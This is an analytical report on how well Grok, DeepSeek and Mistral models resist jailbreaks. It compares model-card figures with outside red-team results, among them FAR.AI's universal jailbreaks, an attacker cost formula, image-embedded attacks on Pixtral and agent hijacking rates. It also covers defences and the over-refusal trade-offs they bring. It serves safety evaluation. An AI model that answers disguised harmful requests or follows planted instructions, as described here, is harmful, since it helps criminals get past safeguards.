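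V4-Pro answered none of the plain requests, so a permissive policy can't explain its attack success rate, as it might for R1. That rate is effectively the breach rate. Judged by its refusals alone, V4-Pro would have ranked with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that held up in FAR.AI's July comparison.

FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, through which businesses send requests to the model. Either DeepSeek did not apply a filter like R1's to the API, or the filter failed. In both cases, the 4.3 percent that DeepSeek reported for R1 with risk control is a poor guide to what its customers got in 2026.

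A plain harmful request is the easiest kind to recognise, and a model can learn to refuse it from similar examples. To refuse the same request inside a false claim of authority, the model must recognise the harm despite the disguise and disregard the claim. Training on plain requests doesn't necessarily teach it to do that. Ying and colleagues found that two other Chinese models, Tencent's Hunyuan and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, each gave unsafe answers to about 4 percent of plain requests. Under jailbreaks, the figure was about 2 percent for Hunyuan and 53 percent for Qwen-Max.

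A refusal test can still show that a model has weak safeguards, if the model answers forbidden requests when asked plainly. But refusing all of them doesn't show that the safeguards are strong, because plain requests are easier to resist than jailbreaks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the reverse case, another Chinese model with downloadable weights that allows more but resists jailbreaks better. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten dual-use tasks that required writing working exploits for software flaws. Yet it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. CAISI judged it potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but warned that people who run such a model themselves can remove its refusals altogether.

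## Grok: does a narrow refusal policy hold under attack?

Grok is a better test than DeepSeek's downloadable R1 of whether a company can enforce a short list of prohibitions. xAI has published a narrow refusal policy for Grok and its own figures on how well each version follows it, while DeepSeek published little about what it wanted R1 to refuse.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated July 14, reports that the model complied with 0.73 percent of forbidden requests under attack. That same week, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 with random combinations of jailbreak techniques and found 63 universal jailbreaks, at an average cost of $58. Both results can be accurate, because an average over many attacks can stay near 1 percent even when some of those attacks work on most requests.

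### A rule about clear intent

xAI acknowledged in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that earlier versions of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and were easy to hijack with planted instructions. The company had launched Grok with a promise to answer questions that other chatbots rejected, but it called both behaviours undesirable, so it evidently didn't see help with serious crime as part of that promise.

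xAI's policy for Grok 4 was to decline requests that show clear intent to do something that threatens "severe, imminent harm to others". The company required clear intent because a model sees little context and often cannot tell malice from curiosity. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it listed the crimes it had in mind:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- violent crime and terrorism
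- hacking, cyberattacks and social engineering
- making or distributing weapons, explosives or the most tightly controlled drugs
- attacks on critical infrastructure
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Hate speech, misinformation and copyright violations are not on the list. Customers can add their own restrictions, such as banning adult content, which implies that Grok allows it by default.

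The wording has since changed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says the model should refuse when a user clearly intends to break the law, but should still answer questions that are only sensitive or controversial. On paper, this forbids more than the earlier wording, because many illegal acts don't threaten anyone with severe harm. Grok 4.5's rule covers clear intent to cause severe harm or engage in criminal activity. All three versions still depend on what the user reveals about their intent.

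### The August 2025 system prompt

In August 2025, xAI reported that it had put the refusal policy into Grok 4's system prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks. xAI says the policy greatly reduced how often the model answered harmful requests, because the model reasoned over it before replying. It says the warning protected the model against common jailbreaks. It also says Grok became more precise, refusing only requests with clear intent to do harm. If so, the prompt made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just stricter.

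xAI published results only for the model with the new prompt. Without the earlier rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the prompt rescued a model that answered most harmful requests or polished one that already refused most of them. The card also contains no over-refusal rate to support the claim about precision.

xAI did publish a before-and-after comparison for honesty. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, Grok 4 Fast was dishonest 47 percent of the time when it reasoned before answering and 63 percent of the time when it did not. xAI then tried adding a few sentences to the system prompt that told the model to be truthful, and the rates fell to 21 and 54 percent. The instruction helped much more when the model could reason about it, which fits xAI's explanation of why the policy improved refusals. It says nothing about how large that improvement was. The 13-model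 experiment by Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts changed refusals only modestly, but their prompts set general priorities, while xAI's named the crimes to refuse.

Putting a safeguard in the system prompt is awkward when customers can write system prompts too. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI placed a fixed safety prompt at the start of every conversation and added the customer's text after it. By Grok 4.20, xAI said it implemented the policy through training. It also ran an automated audit that used detailed scenarios to pressure the model into misbehaving. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18 percent of the scenarios where it acted as an agent, and in 32 percent when the audit overrode the system prompt. Grok 4's rate was 16 percent either way. xAI attributes the increase to Grok 4.20 following system prompts more closely, even those that encourage misuse.

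### What the model cards report

The table shows the main results from the cards for six versions of Grok. The first two columns of figures give the share of forbidden requests that the model answered. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out malicious tasks when asked without a jailbreak, and AgentDojo measures how often planted instructions hijack it.

| Version | Asked plainly | With jailbreaks | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
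|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API (August 2025) | 0% | 0–1% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning (September 2025) | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking (November 2025) | 7% | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | 0% | 0–1% | 30% | 33% |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 1.1% | 0.73% | not reported | not reported |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 0.93% | 0.04% | not reported | not reported |

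xAI had described its test as covering six languages, but it disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that, because of an error, the first two versions had earned their perfect scores in English only. The jump to 7 percent may therefore reflect requests in other languages rather than a weaker model. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the correction, which made its newest model look worse than its predecessors.

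Grok 4.1 Thinking also answered fewer forbidden requests with jailbreaks than without, which seems odd. One likely reason is that xAI counted only jailbreaks that unlocked requests the model would otherwise have refused, which would exclude the 7 percent it already answered. If so, a user who tried every request both ways could have got answers to nearly 9 percent of them (7 percent, plus 2 percent of the remaining 93). Training on similar jailbreak templates may also have made the model more likely to refuse requests that use them.

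Grok 4.1 came with a new input filter for restricted biology and chemistry. In xAI's tests, the filter missed 3 percent of plain biology requests and 20 percent of those that included a prompt injection, meaning text designed to mislead the filter. For chemistry, the miss rates were 0 and 12 percent. If the chat model answered 2 percent of biology requests with an injection, and the two safeguards failed independently, only 0.4 percent of those requests would succeed. The actual rate could be higher, because an injection that gets past the filter may well help to get past the model too.

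Grok 4.20 did much worse as an agent than in chat. It refused almost every forbidden request in conversation, yet it carried out 30 percent of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, about twice Grok 4's rate. Planted instructions hijacked it in a third of AgentDojo's tests, up from 2 percent for Grok 4. AgentHarm's tasks include fraud and cybercrime, which Grok's policy forbids in both chat and tool use, so a lenient policy cannot explain why the model followed it so much less reliably as an agent.

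SpaceXAI reported Grok 4.6's jailbreak results separately for each type of test. On the company's standard set, which mixes published attacks with ones it discovered itself, the compliance rate fell from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5 to 0.04 percent for Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark, it rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent, which is still low but almost 100 times the rate on the standard set. Long attacks spread over many messages succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. SpaceXAI doesn't explain why the rate fell on the standard set and rose on StrongREJECT. Grok may have improved only against attacks its developers already knew about, as happened with the models trained to avoid "purple".

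An outside figure also suggests that the standard set is fairly easy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released after these versions of Grok. If the two tests were equally hard, Grok 4.6 would be about 35 times harder to break than that newer model, which is difficult to believe. The comparison is only rough, because the tests cover different subjects and use different graders.

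xAI's own audit points the same way. In chat scenarios designed to put pressure on the model, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 14 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 did so 33 percent of the time. Even the lower of those rates is twice the highest figure in the first two columns of the table.

### What $58 buys

FAR.AI's researchers built each attack from one of 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, and optional techniques such as a fixed follow-up message. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the 1,000 random attacks and the 500 that a tester chose were a tiny sample.

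Testing every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per subject and kept it for that subject if at least four succeeded. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they tested these on all 72 requests in the subject. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least three quarters of the 72.

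| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Chosen combinations that worked (of 500) | Average cost per universal jailbreak | Stricter estimate (median of five subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |

The 385 successes are more alarming than the $58. Someone with experience picked 500 combinations without tuning them to any particular model, and 77 percent were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 on at least one subject. Even among randomly drawn combinations, about one in 16 succeeded. If that share held for all the valid combinations, Grok 4.5 would have had more than six million universal jailbreaks, far too many to patch one at a time.

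The average cost is simply what the researchers spent on random combinations divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This counts ten near-copies of one attack as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests combinations one by one and stops at the first reliable success. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and runs the rest up to 103 times to confirm that they work. The expected cost is:

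cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*N*/*W*) × *r*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the eight-request check, *N* is the number of combinations, *W* is the number expected to pass both checks, and *r* corrects for near-copies. Suppose an attempt costs one cent, a fifth of combinations pass the first check, and one in 100 passes both. The attacker then makes 27 attempts per combination and works through 100 combinations, which costs $27. If near-copies double the search, the cost rises to $54.

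By this estimate, Grok 4.5 is still the cheapest of the four models to break, but breaking Gemini costs a little over twice as much, down from almost five times as much. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions. All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

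The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound. With no successes, *W* would be zero and the cost infinite, so the researchers used the largest expected number of successes that could still plausibly have produced none by chance, which is about three. The bound therefore depends on how many combinations they tried. It also applies to Grok 4.5 on biology, where they found no universal jailbreak either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack as getting harmful information in every domain tested, but under the technical report's definition, a universal jailbreak has to work in only one.

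### How both sets of results can be right

Both tests examined the same model in the same week with reasoning set to high, so neither a newer version nor a weaker setting explains the gap. Most of the gap arises because xAI reports the average share of forbidden requests that Grok answered across many attacks, while FAR.AI counts the attacks that worked on most requests.

A universal jailbreak gets answers to at least 54 of the 72 requests in one subject, which is 15 percent of all 360 requests. If each of the 63 random successes worked in a single subject and every other attempt failed, the average success rate would be 63/1,000 × 15 percent, or about 0.9 percent. That is a minimum, but it is close to xAI's 0.73 percent. Someone who read only the average would conclude that Grok almost never breaks, although one attack in 16 would work on at least three-quarters of the requests in a subject,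 and an attacker could reuse that one and ignore the other 15.

Averaging is not the whole explanation, because the same arithmetic gives a minimum average of 385/500 × 15 percent, or about 12 percent, for the 500 chosen combinations. Either xAI's attacks were much weaker against Grok than those chosen by a single experienced tester, or xAI's forbidden requests were much easier to refuse. The company says its attacks include recent and state-of-the-art techniques, in the user's message or the system prompt and over one or several messages. But a developer that trains its model on the attacks it knows about will naturally do well on a test made from similar ones.

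A difference in policy is a weaker explanation. Half of FAR.AI's requests state no harmful intent, so a model that refuses only when harmful intent is clear could have answered some of them within its policy. But that half contains only 36 requests per subject, and a universal jailbreak needs 54 answers. Every universal jailbreak therefore drew at least 18 answers to requests in the other half, where the harmful purpose is plain and xAI's stated rule requires refusal.

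Grading errors are an even weaker explanation. On the earlier Grok 4.3, the automated grader wrongly counted only 3 percent of failed attacks as successes, and most of its mistakes were successful attacks that it counted as failures.

Filters matter more, because the model cards test safeguards that not every customer gets. xAI says only that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters for severe harms. FAR.AI tested Grok through the API, where filters blocked most plain biology requests but none about explosives or cyberattacks. If a filter still stops more than a quarter of the disguised requests in a subject, an attack will usually miss the three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak, however weak the chat model is. Grok's clean result on biology is therefore compatible with attacks that got answers to half the biology requests.

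xAI does seem to have made real progress on biology. The chosen combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many as the older one or more. Whatever xAI improved between the two versions protected one subject and left the rest exposed.

F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) also reports that Grok 4.5 was weak. It entered the company's security board at the bottom, while Claude Fable 5 entered at the top. F5 is a security vendor and benefits when customers worry about their models, but it has no obvious reason to single out Grok. FAR.AI plans to test each major new release, but its July results do not cover Grok 4.6 or its successor, Grok 4.7. The order of the models could also change under multi-turn attacks, since Cisco (2026) found that single-turn results do not predict resistance to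 them.

### The stricter model on cyberattacks was easier to break

HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own cybersecurity test, gives the opposite impression of Grok. It resembles a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and it mixes harmless requests, which a model should complete, with requests it should refuse. SpaceXAI reports how many of the requests that should be refused each model carried out with its maker's usual safeguards on.

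| Model | Harmful and dual-use requests completed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% |

In this table, Grok is by far the strictest model. But FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $24, the lowest in its study, and found none in GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. For cyberattacks, the three models that allowed more were harder to break.

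SpaceXAI counts borderline and dual-use requests among those that a model should refuse, and OpenAI may well want its model to help with some of them, so GPT-5.6 Sol's high score does not mean that OpenAI's safeguards failed a third of the time. FAR.AI's 72 plain cyber requests leave less room for such disagreement, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of them, compared with three for Grok 4.5. OpenAI's filters also blocked 88 percent of those requests before they reached the model, while letting through a good share of HackerBench's. Most likely, OpenAI aims to refuse a narrower range of cybersecurity requests than SpaceXAI does and enforces that policy better.

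SpaceXAI also labelled the measure inconsistently, calling it "harmful compliance" in July and harmful and dual-use compliance in an August chart. The text beside that chart referred only to dual-use requests, yet the scores for Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were the same as in July. Readers of the July card would have concluded that rival models often help with clearly malicious hacking, which the August description does not support. The company also corrected some HackerBench results five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card.

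The $24 figure needs at least as much caution. It is an average from a random search, and under the stricter estimate a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206. That moves cyber from the cheapest of the four subjects in which Grok was broken to the most expensive, above explosives at $164, radiological and nuclear weapons at $136, and chemistry at $102. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-copies of one another or only just met the threshold for success. An attacker who skipped the eight-request check and fully tested every combination would need about $954.

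None of these prices would deter a determined criminal. The finding that Grok's cyber safeguards broke is among the most reliable in the study. In the sample that people checked, the grader never marked a failed cyber attack as successful, and it missed fewer successful attacks in cyber than in any other subject. Outside experts also agreed that the cyber requests were clearly meant for misuse, but they were more divided about chemistry and explosives.

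The researchers did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate, but Grok can do damage. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4.5 reproduced about 80 percent of the known software flaws in CyberGym, a public test of hacking ability, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 84 percent.

### Whether Grok still counts as permissive

xAI still presents itself as a company that restricts little. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI wrote that it does not restrict "any legitimate use case" and that its safeguards are "non-intrusive". The first promise is missing from the Grok 4.6 card, although the company kept its commitment never to fall back silently on a weaker model.

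In biology, Grok no longer follows the original rule about clear intent. SpaceXAI tests Grok on biology questions that are not malicious but could contribute to a weapon. Grok 4.5 refused 83.3 percent of the most severe group, and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7 percent. A policy that forbade only clear criminal intent would allow most of these questions. For biological weapons, SpaceXAI has in effect adopted a rule about content, which a user cannot get around by inventing a good reason. Its HackerBench scores suggest a similar shift on cybersecurity.

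This may be part of why biology held up, since a filter can enforce a rule about content by detecting the topic, without judging the user's motives. But Grok also had a chemistry filter, and attacks on chemistry still succeeded. Attacks also succeeded on the same four subjects against Gemini, which has no reputation for permissiveness, so the rule about intent can't be the main reason Grok failed on them.

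The rule visibly affected which requests Grok 4.5 answered without a jailbreak. All 15 came from the half of FAR.AI's list that states no harmful intent, and seven of them concerned radiological and nuclear weapons. This pattern would be expected from a model that has learned to look for intent. But Grok had rated all but one of the 360 requests as harmful (the researchers counted a blocked rating as "harmful"). It therefore answered at least 14 requests that it had apparently recognised as ones to refuse, which looks more like unreliable enforcement of the rule than permission to answer.

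Grok's published policy is still permissive on politics, crude humour and adult content. Training it to answer freely on those subjects could in principle have caused its weakness on weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI's leaderboard can't rule this out, because it covers only subjects on which Grok is supposed to be strict.

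## Mistral: what changes when safeguards are added to a low-refusal model

Anyone can download the weights of many Mistral models, so outsiders can retrain them to test whether better safeguards would resist attacks. Outsiders can attack Grok too, but they can't retrain it. Researchers have added defences to Mistral 7B and then attacked each version in the same ways. Because every version starts from the same weights, differences in the results come from the defences.

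### Which releases were permissive on purpose

Mistral's documents show a deliberately permissive stance for models it released in 2023, but its notice about Mistral 7B's missing moderation mechanism sounds more like a description of unfinished work than a refusal policy. The notice called the model a quick demonstration and invited outsiders to help make it respect guardrails. Mistral released the model that September and, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, added the notice only after Röttger had publicised the model's answers.

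The model's behaviour also looked unplanned. 404 Media found that it would explain how to attack a stranger but refused a similar question about domestic violence and recommended a therapist. A company that had decided to allow or forbid violent requests would be unlikely to treat the two questions differently.

Mistral was clearer in December, when it released a larger model called Mixtral. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) told developers that they could prompt the model to ban some outputs, and that without such a prompt it "will just follow whatever instructions are given". *Mixtral 8X7B* (2023), a copy of what appears to be Mistral's documentation from that month, describes both Mixtral and version 0.2 of Mistral 7B as "not tuned for safety". It explains that Mistral wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes.

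These statements don't automatically apply to later models. In 2025 a spokesperson said that Mistral "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety", as Pascale Davies reported in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. Mistral's terms of service, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, also mention automated moderation and an enforced usage policy. But a usage policy applies to customers, and Mistral can forbid a use without training its models to refuse it, so outsiders can't infer the refusal policy from the terms.

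### The parts a customer adds

Mistral leaves most enforcement to separate tools. When it began selling its moderation service in November 2024, Mistral AI argued in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) that "system level guardrails are critical". The same service already ran in Le Chat, the company's own chatbot. Le Chat users therefore had a safeguard that businesses running the bare model would have had to add themselves.

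Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes the current version of these safeguards. The customer sets a threshold from 0 to 1 for each category, and the service blocks any request that scores above it before the request reaches the model. The categories include violence, crime, self-harm and jailbreak attempts, as well as medical, legal and financial advice. Setting a threshold to 1 turns that category off. A customer can therefore make the same model much stricter than ChatGPT about medical questions or leave it almost unrestricted.

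Mistral's built-in guardrails check requests but not answers, so a customer who also wants answers checked has to call the moderation service separately. If that service fails, requests still go through unless the customer has chosen to block them.

Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, goes further by letting the customer write the rule. The customer supplies some context, a yes-or-no question such as whether a text promotes violence, and the text or image to check. Shieldstral then computes a score *s* from how strongly it leans towards each answer:

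*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

Here *z*_yes and *z*_no are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no". By default, it flags anything above 0.5.

A permissive developer needs a filter that can tell a forbidden subject from an unpleasant but permitted one. According to the technical report *Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral trained its Shieldstral filter to do this by having a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. Shieldstral then had to answer "yes" to a question about the broken rule and "no" to a question about the other. On a test of such distinctions, it reached an F1 score of 91.3 percent, a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

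Shieldstral's average F1 on general text safety tests was lower, at 84.9 percent. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and as many false alarms as misses, that score would mean the filter misclassified about 15 percent of each. Benchmarks contain many more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does, so the filter would probably raise fewer false alarms in a real service. These scores measure how well Shieldstral classifies text, not how often attacks succeed against a Mistral chat model with Shieldstral in front of it.

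*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compared several kinds of filters and found that they often blocked too much or slowed the system down. Mistral Large, one of the company's bigger chat models, took about 1.3 seconds per check, or nearly nine seconds when it reasoned first.

### A safety prompt that worked on plain requests

Before these filters, Mistral offered a short system prompt that told the model to avoid harmful and unethical content. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it was an early test of adding a safeguard to a low-refusal model.

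*Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that the model declined every harmful question in the company's test when given Mistral's safety prompt. The prompt also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 6.84 to 6.58 out of 10. With the system prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2, Mistral 7B scored 6.38. Mistral also asked both models how to "kill" (close) a Linux process. With their safety prompts on, Mistral 7B answered and Llama 2 refused.

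*XSTest* (2023), an outside test by Röttger and colleagues, gave slightly less favorable results. It has 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Without a safety prompt, Mistral 7B answered nearly all the safe requests and most of the unsafe ones. With a safety prompt, it refused far more of the unsafe requests, but it also refused more safe ones and still fully answered seven unsafe ones. Llama 2 fully answered none of the unsafe requests but refused the most safe ones. A single refusal threshold would produce this trade-off between refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones.

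All of these were plain requests. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* calls its test questions "adversarial", but describes them as questions that deliberately ask for forbidden content, which is different from disguising the request. The perfect score therefore means that no-attack compliance fell to zero on that test, but the attack success rate is still unknown. Mistral has since deprecated the prompt and recommends its custom guardrails instead.

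### Two high attack rates without a baseline

The best-known attack results for Mistral come from the *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) by Enkrypt AI, a company that sells safety tools. The company's testers attacked Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two models that accept images, with 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On average, 68 percent of the prompts produced harmful content, and for the weapons prompts the figure was 90 percent.

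The testers turned every prompt into a combination of text and image. Enkrypt AI's *Read the latest press release on the multimodal AI red teaming safety* (2025) explains that the harmful instructions were in the images, not in the visible text. A filter that reads only text could easily miss them, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* describes the company's current moderation model as a service for text. Shieldstral, which came out more than a year after these attacks, can check images.

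The 68 percent figure comes without a compliance rate for requests made with no attack, so we can't tell how much the images contributed. For child exploitation, this hardly matters for policy. Mistral says it has zero tolerance there, so an answer that gave real help would be a failure with or without an attack. However, the reviewers also counted suggestive language and failure to end the conversation as unsafe, which is a lower bar than real help.

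The comparisons with other companies' models are less precise. Enkrypt AI reports that the Pixtral models were 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce child exploitation content. For weapons, its report gives a ratio of 40 in the summary and 18 in the detailed findings. If Pixtral's rate was 90 percent, those ratios imply rates of about 2 and 5 percent for the other models. Either gap is large, and Enkrypt AI's commercial interest is unlikely to explain all of it.

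The other result comes from an academic paper, *Evaluating Mistral 7B Instruct Jailbreak Vulnerabilities*. Jamshidi, Ahmady Phoulady and Moni (2026) sent 3,200 jailbreak prompts to version 0.3 of Mistral 7B and report an average attack success rate of 74.2 percent. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal, so a useless answer could count as a success, as happened with the keyword search that counted translations as jailbreaks.

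This headline figure also comes without the model's compliance rate on plain requests, those sent without an attack, and how to interpret it depends heavily on that rate. An earlier version of Mistral 7B answered 46 percent of HarmBench's plain requests. If version 0.3 had done the same here, the attacks would have turned at least 52 percent of its refusals into answers. If it had answered 70 percent of the plain requests, that minimum would be only 14 percent.

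The results by subject suggest that both a permissive policy and weak safeguards played a part. The attack success rate was 86.5 percent for politically sensitive requests, many of which a permissive developer might allow, but it was also 87.5 percent for child abuse content. The refusals were weak evidence of safety training too. Jamshidi and colleagues classified only 48.85 percent of them as based on policy, and in the rest the model said it was unable to do the task. If that split covers every refusal in the test, the model refused only about one prompt in eight on policy grounds.

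### Eight defences on the same weights

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison those tests lack. They took Mistral 7B v0.2, one of the models described as not tuned for safety, and trained a separate copy with each of eight defences. They attacked each copy and measured how often it refused harmless requests.

The table gives results for WildGuardTest, a set of jailbreak prompts, and for all attacks combined. The overall average gives equal weight to attacks that use the model's internals and attacks that use only prompts.

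| Defence | WildGuardTest attack success | Average attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 46.1% | 13.5% |
| WHP (replaces words linked to unwanted knowledge) | 38.2% | 47.7% | 13.6% |
| DPO (trains on better and worse answers) | 15.8% | 16.9% | 59.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 13.7% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| XB (moves harmless requests away from refusal) | 6.0% | 11.0% | 27.4% |
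| TA (adds or subtracts learned changes in the weights) | 5.4% | 13.0% | 60.7% |
| CB (disrupts the activations behind harmful answers) | 4.7% | 9.3% | 37.5% |
| NPO (trains the model to forget harmful knowledge) | 3.5% | 5.3% | 68.3% |
| RB (CB with extra constraints) | 1.6% | 4.0% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight defences greatly reduced attack success, so Mistral 7B's weakness was not permanent. But they increased over-refusal by very different amounts. RB stopped nearly all attacks but also refused four-fifths of the harmless requests. The method Zhang and colleagues designed cut average attack success by about three quarters while raising over-refusal by less than eight percentage points.

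The harmless requests came from benchmarks designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals of this kind. Common ability tests would barely reveal the problem, though. On MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, the RB copy scored 59.0 percent and the original 59.1.

Llama 3 8B, a stricter model, had an average attack success rate of 13.7 percent and an over-refusal rate of 40.3 percent without any added defence. The CB copy of Mistral had lower rates on both. Undefended Qwen2.5 7B refused 15.1 percent of harmless requests, about the same as undefended Mistral, but attacks on it succeeded only 18.1 percent of the time. Mistral's low over-refusal rate therefore can't explain why it was so much easier to break than Qwen.

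The WildGuardTest results overstate how well the defences work, because some of their training data came from the same source. Attacks that hide a request inside computer code were less like the training data. NPO allowed 3.5 percent of attacks on WildGuardTest but 48.5 percent of the code attacks, slightly more than the 45.0 percent for the undefended model. DPO and TA also did worse than the undefended model on the code attacks.

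### Reducing refusals while keeping the defence

Adding a defence to Mistral 7B changes both what the model is meant to refuse and how reliably it refuses. The training examples reflect someone else's view of what counts as harmful, so a copy that refuses more has in effect also been given a broader refusal policy. Comparing it with the original therefore doesn't isolate the effect of permissiveness.

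Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating it by testing the parts of their method. They began with a defence that did nothing to limit over-refusal, then made two changes. One gives less weight to malicious training examples whose activations resemble those of harmless requests. The other puts the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so that the model learns to consider more context before it refuses.

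| Model and training | Over-refusal | WildGuardTest attack success | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, defence only | 36.5% | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B, with both changes | 21.0% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, defence only | 46.6% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, with both changes | 26.3% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

Reducing mistaken refusals in Mistral 7B tripled the jailbreak success rate on one test and doubled it on the other. This is some of the most direct evidence that a more permissive model can be easier to break. But Llama 3 lost even more of its mistaken refusals and stayed about as hard to break as before. The link evidently depends on the model, as Joad and colleagues found when they removed refusal directions from three other models.

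Zhang and colleagues compare refusal to a spring. Llama 3 starts under high tension, so a developer can loosen it a lot, while Mistral 7B starts relaxed and needs more careful adjustment. If they are right, a company that starts with a low-refusal model will have less room for error when it adds safeguards.

Part of Mistral's increase may also come from giving less weight to some malicious examples, which weakens safety training on the examples that are hardest to tell from harmless requests. Training details also mattered a lot. In a separate comparison, Mistral trained with two different lengths of added harmful text had similar over-refusal (18 and 21 percent) but HarmBench success rates of 47 and 23 percent.

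### A defence that improved both

The defence in *TERM*, from November 2026, leaves the weights alone and acts while the model writes. Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide which earlier words to draw on for the next one. TERM measures how widely that attention is spread and compares it with how widely it was spread while the model read the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse for several words, a control signal *C* rises from 0 towards 1. TERM then multiplies one layer's contribution to the model's internal state by:

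*ω* = max(−1, 1 − *βC*)

The constant *β* sets how strongly the defence reacts. When *C* is near zero, the layer works almost normally. As *C* rises, the layer's contribution shrinks and can reverse.

The researchers tried seven kinds of jailbreak on three models, none of them from Mistral.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, TERM | Over-refusal, undefended | Over-refusal, TERM |
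|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

TERM beat its rivals on both measures, and it made all three models harder to break and less prone to mistaken refusals than they were without a defence. When the researchers removed the comparison with the prompt, the defence still blocked 94 percent of attacks on Llama 3.1, but over-refusal rose to 78 percent.

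Not every model improved on both attack success and over-refusal, either. On Gemma 3 4B, TERM cut attack success from 57 to 37 percent but raised over-refusal from 8.7 to 11.7 percent. On Qwen3 14B, attack success fell by about six percentage points, but over-refusal rose from 2.9 to 7.4 percent.

The results in *TERM* are not comparable with those from Zhang and colleagues because the two teams used different attacks and different over-refusal tests. Even for the same undefended model, Qwen2.5 7B, one team found an average attack success rate of 58.6 percent and the other 18.1 percent. TERM's lower over-refusal rates therefore do not show that it would outperform Zhang and colleagues' method on Mistral 7B.

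TERM also reacts to patterns of attention, regardless of the developer's policy. The over-refusal tests cover harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so a developer that permits explicit fiction or crude insults would still need to check whether TERM blocks them. Shieldstral is better suited to applying a developer's policy because its customers can state the rule.

### From small open models to frontier ones

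These experiments support the view that weak safeguards make small open models easy to break. Adding safeguards can make a model released with almost no safety training much harder to break, sometimes with only a modest increase in mistaken refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained for no more than 180 steps, so cost is a poor reason to leave a model of this size undefended. But anyone who downloads the model can still remove the defence.

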